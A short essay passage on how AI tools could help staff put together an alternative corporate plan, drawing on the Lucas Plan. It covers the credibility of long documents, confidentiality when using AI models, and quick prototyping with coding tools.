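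A plan's length is also no longer good evidence of the work behind it. The hours Lucas employees put into their plan impressed *The Engineer*, but a manager who receives 1,000 pages today may assume that a model wrote them in an afternoon. Named experts willing to defend the figures, or a hospital that has agreed to a trial, would be more persuasive.

Staff would also have to choose their tools carefully. Google may be able to read what employees type into its internal systems, and sending confidential details to a competitor's model could breach their contracts. They could avoid both problems by running an openly available model on their own computers and giving it only public information.

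AI could help most with prototypes. The road-rail bus needed a coach and a workshop. But a few engineers with coding tools could build a working version of a hospital records checker in days, test it on invented patient records, and let doctors try it before asking management for anything.
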